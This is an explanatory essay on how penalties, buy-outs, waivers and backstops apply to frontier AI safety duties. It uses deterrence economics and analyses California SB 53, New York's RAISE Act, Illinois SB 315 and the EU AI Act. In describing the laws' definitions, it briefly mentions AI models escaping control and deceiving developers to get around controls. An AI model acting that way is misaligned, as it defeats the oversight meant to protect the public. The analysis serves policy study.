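# Enforcing AI safety duties: penalties, waivers and shortfalls that are hard to measure

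## How penalties, buy-outs, waivers and backstops are meant to work

AI safety duties are legal obligations on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify these companies, known as frontier developers, by the amount of computing they use in training. Rules in the European Union and several American states now require frontier developers to look for severe risks in their models, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Developers must also write a safety framework, a document that explains how they test for such risks and what they do when they find them.

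Duties of this kind are easy to write but hard to check. A developer that tests a model for two weeks may publish much the same report as a careful one that tests for three months. If no accident follows, people outside the company may never learn that it did less testing. An inspector who asks for the records will see which tests the company ran, and has to judge from those whether it should have run others and whether the staff really tried to make the model fail.

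A shortfall is the gap between the safety work a rule requires and the work a firm did. An electricity supplier that must buy a tenth of its power from wind farms has a countable duty, because an official can check a register at the end of the year and count the missing certificates. A duty to test a model thoroughly is a hard-to-measure duty, because a shortfall shows only through inspection, judgement or a later accident. Many AI rules contain both kinds. For example, a rule may require a developer to publish its framework by a deadline, which anyone can check, and require its engineers to follow the framework carefully, which hardly anyone can check.

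Legislators have four main instruments for getting firms to comply. A sanction, the most familiar, is a penalty for conduct that stays forbidden even after the firm has paid. A buy-out payment is a set price per unit of shortfall that a firm may lawfully pay instead of complying. A waiver is a regulator's permission not to meet a duty, in whole, in part or for a time. A backstop is a stronger power for the regulator to use when fines fail, such as ordering a firm to stop, recalling a product or removing a licence. Economists have studied all four, mostly with burglars, polluters and careless drivers in mind, and much of what they found depends on how well the enforcer can see the shortfall.

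### The deterrence condition

The usual starting point is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker set aside theories of the criminal character and assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from the other uses of their time and resources. Suppose an offence brings a gain Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f. The offender's expected utility is then

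pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. A firm that cares only about its average profit, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, values money at its face amount, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. What such a firm gains by skipping safety work is the cost it saves. Write c for that cost and F for the fine, and the firm complies if

c < pF.

The product pF is the expected penalty: the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

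For a firm of this type, a rare large fine and a frequent small one with the same expected value are equivalent. The rare large fine costs the government less, because inspectors have to be paid while a fine only transfers money. Becker pointed out that the cheapest policy would therefore be to inspect almost nobody and punish the few offenders caught very severely. This conclusion fails if offenders enjoy risk, and Becker thought that many criminals did, since the studies then available usually found that the chance of conviction affected crime more than the size of the punishment. Becker also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, which matters more for companies than a taste for risk does. If a very large fine F lowers the chance of conviction p, the calculation can no longer treat F and p as independent.

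In a laboratory experiment on safety spending, Kogler (2021) had participants play business owners for 18 rounds, with audit chances between 10% and 20% and safety costs of 20% or 40% of income. A higher penalty had a positive influence on compliance. However, nobody had to judge whether the safety work was any good, because participants either paid the amount due or did not.

### When inspectors make mistakes

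Becker's condition assumes that only violators pay. With a hard-to-measure duty the enforcer will sometimes penalise a firm that did the work, because its records were poor or because an accident happened in spite of it. Let v be the chance that a violator pays the fine and w the chance that a complier does. A firm that complies can expect to lose c + wF, and one that does not can expect to lose vF. Compliance is cheaper when

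c < (v − w)F.

The incentive to comply comes from the difference between a violator's chance of being fined and a complier's. If a regulator fines both equally often, its fines create no incentive to comply, however large they are.

In an invented example, full safety testing of a new model costs a developer $50 million, and the law caps the fine at $1 million, which is of the same order as the fines in some current AI statutes. Even if the regulator catches every violator and never errs, the developer saves $49 million by skipping the tests. If the fine is instead $900 million, with v at 10% and w at 4%, the incentive to comply is 6% of the fine, or $54 million, which exceeds the cost of testing by only $4 million. The table shows how sensitive this result is.

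| Fine | Violator's chance of paying (v) | Complier's chance of paying (w) | Incentive, (v − w)F | Does testing at $50 million pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 0% | $1 million | No |
| $900 million | 10% | 4% | $54 million | Barely |
| $900 million | 10% | 5% | $45 million | No |
| $200 million | 30% | 4% | $52 million | Barely |

One more wrongful penalty per hundred honest firms is enough to stop a $900 million fine from deterring violations. With better detection, a fine less than a quarter as large would deter them as well. Becker's condition also leaves out the honest developer's expected loss, which is $36 million when the fine is $900 million and the chance of a wrongful penalty is 4%.

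Minimising a regulator's mistakes is a different aim from making v − w large. A stricter standard of proof protects compliers but lets more violators go, so it can reduce the total number of errors while weakening the incentive to comply. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, an economic comparison of standards of proof, argues that the common law standard used in courts probably does not minimise expected error, but may well give people the strongest incentive to behave as they should.

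So far the developer has had to choose between full testing and none. When a duty is hard to measure, it can also do a thin version of the work. Suppose that thin testing costs $10 million and looks respectable enough that the chance of a fine is 5%. With the fine at $900 million, no testing costs the developer an expected $90 million, full testing $86 million and thin testing $55 million, so it will choose thin testing. Moving from thin to full testing costs another $40 million and lowers the chance of a fine by only one percentage point, which saves an expected $9 million. The fine would have to exceed $4 billion before full testing became cheaper than thin testing.

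### Vague standards

The incentive to comply therefore depends on how much each further piece of work lowers the chance of a penalty. Calfee and Craswell (1985) built a general model of this in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their firms face rules with words like "reasonable" and learn only afterwards where the court draws the line. In one example, a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields must decide how much to spend on spark arresters without knowing how much a court will find sufficient.

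In slightly altered notation, let x be the firm's shortfall, B(x) what the firm gains from it and L(x) the harm that others can expect to suffer. Let q(x) be the chance that a court finds x too large, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. The firm's expected profit is B(x) − q(x)L(x). For society the best level, x\*, is the one at which a little more shortfall would gain the firm exactly as much as it costs everybody else. At that level the firm's own profit changes with x at the rate

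[1 − q(x\*)]L′(x\*) − q′(x\*)L(x\*),

where the dashes mark rates of change. If the expression is positive, the firm does better with a larger shortfall and takes too little care. If it is negative, the firm takes too much.

The part with 1 − q is the familiar effect of escaping punishment, where the firm has little incentive to prevent harm it will probably never pay for. The part with q′ has the opposite effect. Taking slightly more care makes the firm slightly less likely to have to pay anything, so when the payment would be large, the firm can gain from extra care even if that care costs more than the harm it prevents. Calfee and Craswell showed that overcompliance can result even when courts err equally often in both directions.

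The model also covers a fixed fine, the form that many statutes use. The right fine is L′(x\*)/q′(x\*), the extra harm from a little more shortfall divided by the extra chance of being fined for it. The traditional rule instead divides the total harm by the total chance of punishment. The two rules agree when there are only two options, such as committing a murder or not. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, revisited the traditional rule and found that it generally misses the best penalty under two of the regimes compared there. Under one of those two, any error makes the penalty too high.

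Vague standards and hard-to-observe testing affect developers differently. If a regulator can see exactly what tests a developer ran, but nobody knows how many it will consider enough, each added test makes a fine much less likely (q′ is large), and the developer may well test too much. If the regulator cannot tell a good test from a poor one, better testing hardly changes the chance of a fine (q′ is close to zero), and only the incentive to take too little care remains. A developer can face both problems at once, and would then probably produce more paperwork than anyone needs and search less for dangerous behaviour than the rule intends.

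Firms often dislike vague rules, even though vagueness might seem to give them room. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, attributes this to how regulators choose their targets. When larger departures from the law are more likely to draw enforcement, more uncertainty lowers a firm's profit, and large companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on how firms take legal positions when the law is uncertain, adds that less uncertainty tends to bring more compliant positions, and that the market for legal advice weakens compliance over time. Clearer rules would therefore help with the vague part of a safety duty, but they do little for the part that an inspector cannot see.

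### Prices and sanctions

All the reasoning above treats a fine as one more cost. Lawyers have long objected that a fine also marks the conduct as wrong. The legal scholar Robert Cooter gave the distinction its best-known economic form in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), where a price is what one pays for doing something permitted and a sanction is what one pays for doing something forbidden. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching summary of the article, stresses that a person's costs jump when they cross the line into forbidden conduct. Because of this jump, most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, and the exact size of the sanction matters less than putting the line in the right place. A price, which has no such jump, suits cases where compliance costs differ greatly between firms, since each firm can work out for itself how much to comply.

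A firm's expected penalty jumps at the legal line only if the firm can predict what the regulator will accept and the regulator can tell whether the firm has complied. Otherwise, the expected penalty rises gradually as testing gets thinner, and the firm weighs the cost of more testing against the chance of being penalized. A sanction for thin safety testing may therefore work much like a low price, even if nobody intended it to.

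In *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, the philosopher Mark Migotti denies that penalties and prices are interchangeable, even in practice. He concedes that it is easy to make certain penalties look just like prices, but denies that the essential function of both is to attach costs to actions. This seems right as an account of what a fine means, but experiments are needed to show whether the people who pay fines see them that way.

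A well-known experiment on fines took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six centres chosen at random and left the other four unchanged. The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, and the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. They removed the fine after twelve weeks and kept counting for another four.

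In the six centres, the average rose from 8 late arrivals a week before the fine to about 16 while it was in force, and to nearly 19 after its removal. In the other four, it fell from 10 to about 8. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and said they could not tell from their data which was right. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, and stopped feeling so once they could pay for the service. Or they may have concluded that a fine of 10 shekels was the worst that would ever happen to them.

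The result has been cited far more often than it has been tested. *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, a post on the blog Bet On It, quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who looked into the procedure and reported that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records. Rubinstein could not get permission to speak with the teachers. The experimenters ran the study again in ten centres over 18 weeks, keeping records for each family and arranging for Rubinstein to telephone the managers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports that lateness went up again, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This answers some of the doubts, though the same two researchers produced both sets of data.

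In a laboratory test, *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people to take on a task and let them break the agreement, which left a partner with extra work. Some could break it for free, some had to pay the partner a small amount, and some had to pay the partner in proportion to the extra work. On average, the payments made no difference to compliance, but people whom a separate measure had classed as considerate complied less when there was a payment, and more selfish people complied more. When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that nobody could mistake it for compensation, the considerate people complied more.

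Ordinary deterrence still works. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, used traffic data from the United States and Israel and found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught went up. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought a large enough fine would have made the parents arrive on time. But small fines can backfire when people had been avoiding the conduct for other reasons. In an AI company, those people would be the engineers who test models because they think testing matters, and a small, routine fine could give their managers a reason to overrule them. This remains a conjecture, because none of the experiments described here studied companies.

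### Buy-outs and the price ceiling

Sometimes the legislator wants firms to be able to pay a set price instead of complying. A quota fixes how much of something firms must supply, but the legislator seldom knows what that will cost them, and the quota still binds if the cost turns out to be ten times the estimate. A tax fixes the cost per unit but leaves the quantity uncertain. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines the two for water pollution. Firms trade a fixed number of licences to pollute, but a firm may pollute beyond its licences if it pays a set charge. No firm will pay more for a licence than the charge, so the charge acts as a price ceiling. A subsidy for unused licences acts as a price floor.

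A buy-out payment sets a ceiling on what a quota can cost. Suppose a rule requires each firm to hand in 100 certificates of some useful activity, or pay a buy-out of $80 for each missing one. If certificates cost $50, firms hand in all of them. If the cost rises to $200, they pay the buy-out instead, and no firm spends more than $8,000. The legislator knows the most that firms will have to spend, but can no longer be sure how much of the activity the rule will produce. Several countries run renewable energy quotas this way.

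The effect of these schemes depends mostly on the size of the payment. If it is too low, the quota becomes a modest tax, and if it is very high, the payment option is never used. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, studied charges that rise with pollution. They concluded that the schedule should be steeper when the regulator is more uncertain about clean-up costs in general, and flatter when it can observe larger differences between firms. They also remarked that regulators rarely use the more inventive schemes in this literature.

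All of these schemes need somebody to count the units, which is easy when the units are certificates in a register. With safety testing, the firm itself would have to declare how much it had left undone and pay accordingly. It will declare a unit of shortfall only if the buy-out price is lower than the expected penalty for hiding that unit, so v, w and F matter here too. The regulator therefore still has to detect hidden shortfalls when a hard-to-measure duty has a buy-out. A buy-out also invites relabelling, in which a firm counts work it would have done anyway towards the duty. For example, a company short of "safety research" can look through its ordinary engineering for projects that might pass under that name.

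When fertiliser washes off many fields into one river, no meter shows how much each farmer contributed. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, described incentives for cases like this, where direct monitoring is difficult and pollution varies by chance even when the farmer has taken precautions. Accidents with AI models would give a regulator a similarly noisy measure of safety work, with the further disadvantage that the worst ones should never happen even once.

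### Waivers

A waiver lets a regulator excuse a firm from a duty when enforcing it would be pointless or harmful. A penalty cannot make a firm do what is impossible, and a rigid deadline might, for example, force a developer to delay an urgent repair to a model already in use. But the firm knows its own difficulties much better than the regulator does, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

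The prospect of waivers also weakens deterrence for everyone else. In the example with the $900 million fine, if a violator has a one-in-ten chance of getting a waiver after the fact, its chance of paying falls from 10% to 9%, the incentive falls from $54 million to $45 million, and skipping the tests becomes cheaper. A firm that counts on a waiver may also prepare so little that it really can't comply by the deadline. A buy-out avoids this by charging for every missing unit, whatever the excuse. A regulator can limit the damage from waivers by granting them only for causes outside the firm's control and by asking for the missing work to be done later.

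### Measured and unmeasured work

When a safety duty is hard to measure, enforcing only the parts that can be counted may draw effort away from the rest. A regulator could, for instance, fine late reports or require a minimum number of tests and a set number of safety staff. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain the problem using an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Strong rewards for the measured tasks raise the effort put into them, and if the tasks compete for the same time and attention, the employee puts less effort into the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more hours on what the test covers and fewer on everything else. The model can thus explain why some employers pay a fixed wage even though they have good, objective measures of output and workers who would respond to them.

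For a developer's safety team, the measured task might be running standard tests and writing up the scores, while the unmeasured task might be an open-ended search for ways the model could do harm. If the team has 100 working days before release, each extra day it spends on the write-up to avoid a fine is a day it can't spend on the search. A heavier fine for missing paperwork can therefore make the model less safe, even as compliance with the measurable rules improves.

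The argument applies only if the two tasks compete for effort. If nobody can fill in the report without first doing the search properly, a fine for a missing report encourages both. A company can also give the tasks to different people, so that pressure on one team does not draw effort from the other. Job design of this kind is one of the remedies that Holmström and Milgrom discuss. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture in economics, describes a gradual move from models that dealt only with pay for performance towards a view in which firms rely heavily on non-monetary instruments. For a regulator, the counterparts would be access to the company's premises, protection for employees who report problems, and a say in who does the testing.

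### Firms that cannot pay

A fine cannot take more than a firm has. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A judgment-proof firm is one whose assets are too small to pay the penalty or damages it may owe. If its assets are A, its incentive to comply is (v − w) multiplied by F or A, whichever is smaller. If the developer in the example has assets of $300 million, the $900 million fine creates an incentive of only $18 million, against testing costs of $50 million. Raising the fine to $10 billion would not increase that incentive. To make it cover the testing costs, the regulator would have to widen the gap between v and w from 6 percentage points to about 17.

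Shavell showed that judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, take too little care and have little reason to insure themselves, since insurance would make them pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Legislators can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets, or by checking the safety work before harm occurs. Even a very large developer that can pay any fine now on the statute book can be judgment-proof against the damages from a catastrophe.

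A backstop, such as an order to withdraw a model, can threaten a firm with a larger loss than a fine can, because the firm's future sales may be worth much more than the money it has today. The order also removes the hazard whether or not the firm responds to incentives. If skipping the tests raises the chance of an order by two percentage points, and the order would cost the developer $2 billion, its incentive to run them grows by $40 million.

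The firm must believe that the regulator would use its power to order a stop. Such an order also hurts customers who depend on the model, so a regulator may hesitate to issue it, much as Becker's juries hesitate to convict. Gneezy and Rustichini use a simple game to explain how parents in their day-care study responded to a fine for lateness. The owner of a day-care centre is either severe, and able to expel a child, or mild, and able only to charge a fine. While parents do not know which she is, they keep their delays modest. Once she charges the fine, they conclude that she is mild, come as late as they like, and continue to do so after she withdraws it. A regulator that starts with small fines runs the same risk unless firms already know, from the statute and the regulator's actions in other cases, that a harsher sanction can follow.

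## What frontier AI laws punish, excuse and can stop

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share most of their wording. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

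### Duties and maximum penalties

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws gives its full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of models used inside the company, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

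The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for each violation after the first. According to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, a new state office called DIGIT will run the scheme, and the Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, will sue for the main penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same maximum penalties. It requires developers to register from 2027 and, from 2028, to follow a framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

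The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them (including by attacking them), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

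| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Strongest power beyond fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | None over a model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement |
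| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Attorney General; emergency management agency for registration | Ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of world turnover or €15 million | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |

The American maximum penalties were once much higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with an earlier Californian bill that capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 itself started with a maximum of $10 million, and a California Legislature bill analysis lists the cut to $1 million among several late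 amendments. The bill that passed in New York in 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to a column in the New York Law Journal (2025), the governor pressed the penalties "substantially downward" before signing.

All three states require frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold to publish a basic report on each model and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no penalty under those clauses. This could include a young company with rich investors and no product yet that trains a very powerful model.

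### Which shortfalls a regulator can see

The laws contain three sorts of duty, and a regulator is much more likely to notice a shortfall in some than in others. Anyone can check most duties to publish by looking at the developer's website. The law firm Steptoe's examples of possible violations, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, are all failures to produce a document: a missing or outdated framework, missing disclosures and missing incident reports.

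Incident reports are harder to police than the other documents because nobody outside the company can tell how many it failed to file. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, the developer has to report it only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A developer that loses control of a model also has to report it only if death or bodily injury results, unless the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The California Legislature analysis lists this narrowing to incidents "that actually result in harm" among the amendments. Regulators will therefore hear about few of the near misses that could help them identify careless developers.

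The quarterly summaries have a similar weakness. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use. The state can check whether it receives a summary, but a developer that assesses less has less to summarise.

It is hard to measure whether a company has followed its own framework. To learn whether experts really tried to get a model to help with a biological weapon, for example, an Attorney General needs the company's internal records or an employee willing to talk. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. California's amendments removed this protection for contractors, although companies often hire outsiders to test models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After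 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped both whistleblower protection and outside audits from its final law.

Illinois does the most to make such a shortfall visible. Its auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published, though the company can insist on review at its own premises and forbid copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These rules should raise the chance that a violator is penalised, provided that the auditors are competent and independent, which depends a good deal on who chooses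 and pays them. But the audit compares the company's conduct with requirements that the company largely wrote itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company substantially complied even if its framework is weak.

In New York, the outside check will instead come from a new state research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its evaluations could show that a released model is dangerous even though its developer called it safe. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out models still in development and those that companies use only internally.

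A duty to be adequately safe would apply even to a developer that had promised very little. New York's 2025 bill included such a duty, which eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* describes as requiring developers to refrain from deploying models that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final Act does not include it. The opening findings of the California and New York laws mention that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the findings carry no penalty. The EU kept a duty of this kind, since it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and not merely describe how they would. To show that a developer was not adequately safe, a regulator has to judge the model and the precautions together, and experts may well disagree about both.

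Each state sets one maximum penalty for all these duties. In California, a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million either for leaving a model's languages out of a report or for never running the most important test in its framework, though a court would presumably treat the second as far more severe. Because the missing list takes a minute to prove and the missing test might take years of litigation, an Attorney General with few staff will be tempted to pursue the first. Developers who expect this will put their effort into documents, as Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict.

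Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis from the time of signing, lists a requirement that developers state their compliance requirements specifically enough for others to determine readily whether they had followed them. This would have helped, but the final text of the section on frameworks omits it and only requires a description "in detail". Without such a rule, a developer takes a legal risk by being precise. If it promises 200 hours of expert testing and does 150, it has violated its framework, whereas a developer that promised "appropriate" testing can defend almost any number. Making frameworks enforceable may therefore lead lawyers to remove the commitments that others could check.

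### What counts as one violation

SB 53 caps the penalty "per violation" but does not define a violation. If a framework promises 20 tests for every new model and the developer skips all of them for four models in a row, a court could count one violation (for failing to comply with the framework), four (one for each model) or 80 (one for each test). The maximum penalty in California would be $1 million, $4 million or $80 million. In New York and Illinois, it would be $1 million, $10 million or $238 million if every violation after the first counts as a later one.

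In the earlier example, full testing cost $50 million, and a violator was only 6 percentage points more likely to be penalized than a complier. At that rate, the largest of these maximum fines, $238 million, creates an incentive to comply of about $14 million, less than a third of the cost of testing. A maximum of $1 million creates an incentive of $60,000, perhaps a week or two of a senior engineer's pay. A generous count of violations can therefore make a fine noticeable, but it does not make up for poor detection.

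Commentators disagree about whether $1 million is a lot. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls it "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage "proactive compliance and documentation". The New York Law Journal column calls New York's amounts "modest". For the smallest company in the large-developer class, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports, so it took in the maximum fine for a first violation about every 40 minutes. The fine would be smaller still relative to later revenue figures. The prediction about documentation seems right, since documents cost so little to produce that even a small fine is worth avoiding. A fine of this size can also embarrass a company and may worry its customers and insurers, but those effects come from the publicity and would be much the same if the fine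 were half as large.

On the same revenue, the EU's limit of 3% comes to about $390 million. A board would notice a fine that large, but in the example it would create an incentive of only $23 million. The Commission would have to widen the gap between violators' and compliers' chances of being fined to about 13 percentage points before the incentive covered the cost of testing. It has better tools for that than the American states. It can demand documents, require access to a model and evaluate it itself, and it can fine a provider for refusing access or supplying misleading information. A company that hides a poor test instead of repeating it therefore risks a second offence that is easier to prove.

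Daily fines would remove some of the uncertainty about how to count violations. At the end of October 2026, New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, a bill with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS calculates that fines for a repeat violation could reach $90 million over 30 days. A US Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner also proposes daily fines.

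A daily fine suits a continuing failure, such as an unpublished framework, because the total grows until the company fixes it. It is harder to apply to a test the company should have run before release. If the violation lasts until the company runs the test, the fine grows the longer the company hides the omission, which is desirable in a penalty for concealed shortfalls. If the violation ends on the release date, the daily rate adds little. Even on the stricter reading, a $1 million daily fine would have to run for about 830 days to justify spending $50 million on testing at the 6-point gap. A $3 million daily fine would have to run for about 280 days.

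RAISE Act 2.0 would also improve detection. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, and that developers would have to report quarterly how much of their AI research they had automated. The bill covers any frontier developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue, which would close much of the gap for companies without products. These provisions would probably deter violations more than the daily rate would, because a developer pays the $3 million a day only if someone has reason to impose the penalty.

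### Ways out

A developer can avoid a penalty under SB 53 by changing the framework it promised to follow. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's permission, and the new version only has to cover the ten subjects. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

On a plain reading, a developer that discovers on 1 March that its framework requires another month of testing could amend the framework that day, release the model on 2 March and publish the amendment on 31 March. An attentive reader might notice the missing testing sooner, because the report published with the model must summarise the assessments and other steps the company took under its framework. The justification for the amendment also must not be materially misleading, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in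 good faith. Self-amendment therefore works like a waiver that the developer grants itself, on condition that it explains publicly why it lowered its standards. That explanation may do considerable harm to a company that markets itself as careful, and almost none to one whose customers care only about performance.

Frameworks need room to change because a test may turn out to be useless, or a newly discovered danger may call for a different one. A law that froze last year's methods would make models less safe. The present rule treats relaxations and improvements alike, but a legislator could discourage opportunistic changes by, for instance, delaying any relaxation until 30 days after publication while letting improvements take effect at once.

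Some companies' safety frameworks set out in advance when the company may loosen its own requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

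A developer that uses such a clause is following its framework, so under the state laws there is no shortfall to punish. The reasoning has some force for a single company, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. It is weaker when several companies reason the same way. After one careless release, every developer with such a clause could lawfully relax its safeguards, and the extra risks would add up even if each company judged its own to be small. The clauses also let the company decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, when it has a strong commercial reason to find that they are not. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk does not depend on what a provider promised, and a provider could at most cite a rival's conduct in arguing about what is reasonable.

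The state laws also let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a state office may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. Illinois accepts compliance with an equivalent federal regime in place of its whole Act, but only if that regime requires outside audits. These provisions don't excuse developers from the work, because a breach of the federal standard counts as a breach of state law. But a less noticed sentence in SB 53 exempts developers where the Act strictly conflicts with the terms of their contracts with federal government entities. How much that exempts will depend on the contracts, many of which the public will never see.

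European regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI systems under the supervision of a national authority, offer protection from fines in exchange for openness. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The participant is still liable for damage to other people. This exchange can make sense when a duty is hard to measure, because the authority gives up a fine it would have had trouble imposing and learns how the company works. However, the authority needs staff who can tell whether a company is acting in good faith or just presenting itself well.

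The EU has also temporarily excused a whole class of companies. Duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside certain regulated products a year later. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Supporters argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. A general delay is fairer than individual waivers because it does not reward the companies that argue their case best, but companies that prepared on time paid for work that their competitors could put off. As with waivers, firms that expect another delay may prepare late, which makes it harder to refuse.

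In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a much broader system of waivers in the SANDBOX Act of September 2025. A company could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from a federal regulation that hindered its AI product. It would have to describe the risks and how it planned to limit them. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. The agency responsible for the regulation would have 90 days to decide, and if it didn't respond, it would be treated as having no objection. These waivers would not cover the duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which are state laws, but they could cover any future frontier duties that a federal agency wrote into its regulations.

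Such a waiver has little to do with duties that are impossible to perform. Cruz wanted to let companies try things that existing rules discourage, which may be right for an outdated rule with harmless consequences. For a safety duty, the deadline favours the applicant. An agency that needs four months to understand an unfamiliar model loses its say after three, while the applicant, who knows the model best, can choose when to apply and what to emphasise. AI also changes so quickly that a model from the start of a ten-year period would have almost nothing in common with one from the end.

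### Small fines and flexible duties

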